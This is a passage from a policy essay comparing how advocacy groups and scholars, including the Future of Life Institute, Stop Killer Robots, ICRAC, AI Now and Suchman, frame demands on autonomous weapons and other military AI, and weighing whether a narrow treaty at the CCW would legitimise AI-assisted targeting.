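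In 2025 she went further and asked who controls the army that controls the weapon. She and Weber had argued in 2016 that autonomy belongs to an arrangement of people and machines, never to a machine alone. If so, she reasons, the arrangement has no obvious limit, and it includes the officers who plan an operation, the politicians who order it and the citizens in whose name the army fights. She asks whether human control might include "refusal to deploy a weapon system at all" if the war is illegal.

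Suchman's example is Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ who in 2003 leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegates. The US wanted the delegates' governments to support the invasion of Iraq. When told that she worked for the British government, Gun answered that she worked for the British people. The invasion went ahead despite huge demonstrations. Prosecutors dropped the case against Gun in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legality in court. Suchman concludes that control over the use of force requires holding those who start wars accountable and dismantling institutions that have an interest in continuing them.

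The example supports Suchman less than it seems to, because elected representatives did have a say in the invasion. The House of Commons approved it by 412 votes to 149, and Congress had authorised it months earlier. Suchman could reply that they voted on false evidence about Iraqi weapons, and that people cannot control a decision when their government misleads them about the reasons for it. That is a good reply, but it makes her standard very demanding, because it requires honest intelligence and protection for people like Gun as well as a vote, and even then voters might choose war.

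A CCW protocol could hardly include all of this. The CCW regulates how armies fight, while the UN Charter governs whether they may fight at all, and governments that would not agree to negotiate rules on drones will not let a weapons conference review their wars. A treaty could include smaller parts of her idea, such as requiring states to publish their legal reviews of new weapons, tell their parliaments when they deploy autonomous ones, and investigate and disclose the deaths they cause. These duties would have been useful after the strike on Minab, whatever part AI played in it.

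Suchman calls the demand for meaningful human control "vital" to limiting further automation, and she does not ask campaigners to abandon the treaty. But she worries that people who discuss only the control of weapons will come to imagine that reason and good procedures can govern war, and will stop asking how to have less of it.

### What each group asks for

The table compares the demands these organisations and scholars have made in particular documents. The Future of Life Institute column covers its 2015 letter, 2018 pledge, 2021 endorsement of the ICRC's treaty proposal and 2023 film *Artificial Escalation*. The ICRAC column covers its 2009 mission statement and 2018 letter to Google. The AI Now column covers Khlaaf and West's papers of 2024 and 2025, and the last column covers Suchman's 2025 chapter and the 2026 articles by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues. "Silent" means that these documents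 contain no demand on the subject. The Stop Killer Robots column is based on the campaign's website and on accounts of the November conference by Løvold and JURIST, so "not reported" there does not mean that the campaign has no position.

| Subject | Future of Life Institute | Stop Killer Robots | ICRAC | AI Now | Critical scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Yes, through the ICRC's proposal | Yes | Yes: machines should not decide to kill people | Silent | Suchman: ban lethal autonomous weapons |
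| Human control | Ban offensive weapons beyond "meaningful human control" | New law to ensure human control over force | A person must decide to kill | Consider data workers as well as the officer | Suchman: extend it to decisions about war |
| Decision-support systems | Silent, though it publicised the Maven protest | Not reported | Google should leave Maven | Strict limits on failure | Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues: keep language models away from targeting |
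| Police use | Silent | Not reported | Silent | Safeguards on data that agencies buy without a warrant | Silent |
| Nuclear command | Film warns of AI advising nuclear commanders | Not reported | Discuss a ban on nuclear-armed robots | No separate demand | Silent |
| Limits on proliferation | A ban, partly to keep weapons off the black market | Not reported | Arms control talks, but silent on exports | Limit personal data that can train military models | Suchman: arms control and disarmament in general |
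| Military contracts and research funding | No work on lethal autonomous weapons; silent on other military work | Not reported | Google should develop no military technology | Consider separating military and commercial models | Suchman: dismantle militarism and invest in diplomacy |

The groups agree most on the issues in the first two rows, which are also the subjects of the treaty talks. They differ most on the last row, because the Future of Life Institute's pledge does not rule out work like Maven, which ICRAC's letter to Google opposes.

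Nuclear command gets surprisingly little attention, given that Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to cause a global catastrophe mainly through nuclear war. In a 2025 report, Guterres addressed nuclear command more directly than most of these documents do, urging all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans would make any decision to use them.

### Working together at the UN

People from both groups have supported the same campaign at the UN for years. ICRAC helped to found it, Suchman testified to the CCW as an expert, and Russell brought *Slaughterbots* to Geneva the following year. The Future of Life Institute is still contributing, and in October 2026 it published a poll in which 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, though they did not have to choose between a ban and the kind of non-binding text that the US government prefers.

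This cooperation works partly because the UN divides AI into separate subjects. The CCW deals with autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly has begun discussing other military AI, including software that supports targeting. The General Assembly has also set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but only for non-military uses. Russell and Suchman can therefore support the same weapons treaty without agreeing about superintelligence or Google's contracts.

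The division also means that neither discussion covers all of Anthropic's business, because Claude is military AI when an officer uses it to plan a strike but not when a student uses it. The talks on other military AI are also far behind those on autonomous weapons. A state that wants binding rules on systems like Lavender is about where opponents of autonomous weapons were in 2014. In December 2025, 167 states voted to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Only 31 states had sent Guterres their views on the subject, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier.

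### Whether a narrow ban legitimises the rest

Some critical scholars fear that a treaty on autonomous weapons would make other military AI more respectable. An army could truthfully say it obeys the treaty while choosing targets as the Israeli army did in Gaza. The regulated tier adds to this worry because it would amount to a list of autonomous weapons that states may use if they follow the rules.

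The ICRC's case for a treaty gives the critics some support. Its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons", and it tells governments that new rules would provide clarity for developers, avoid costly redesigns and reduce legal risks. These are sensible arguments to put to a defence ministry, but they also give manufacturers reasons to welcome regulation. The ban on blinding lasers set a similar precedent, because it does not cover blindness caused incidentally by the legitimate military use of other lasers.

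Supporters of a narrow treaty reply that a wider demand would achieve nothing. The United States and Russia would not accept even a mandate to negotiate about weapons that act alone. Adding intelligence software, research grants and the decision to go to war would give them more reasons to refuse, and would probably lose the support of many of the 98 states. Meanwhile, armies would keep developing drones that select people as targets.

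This argument is convincing for the CCW, where any additional demand gives someone another reason to object. It is less convincing as a general rule, because the narrow demand has not succeeded either. The vote on other military AI also shows that many states will discuss a broader subject when the immediate commitment is small. Campaigners could seek a ban on anti-personnel weapons in one forum and rules for decision support in another, as long as the first treaty did not make the second harder to get.

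The drafters could reduce that danger by stating that nothing in the text makes any other use of AI in targeting lawful, and that a person's approval does not count as human control unless the person has the time and information to judge the attack. Russell needs the second clause to limit mass killing and Weber needs it to prevent another Lavender, so it is probably the most useful addition both groups could ask for before the drafting ends in 2028.
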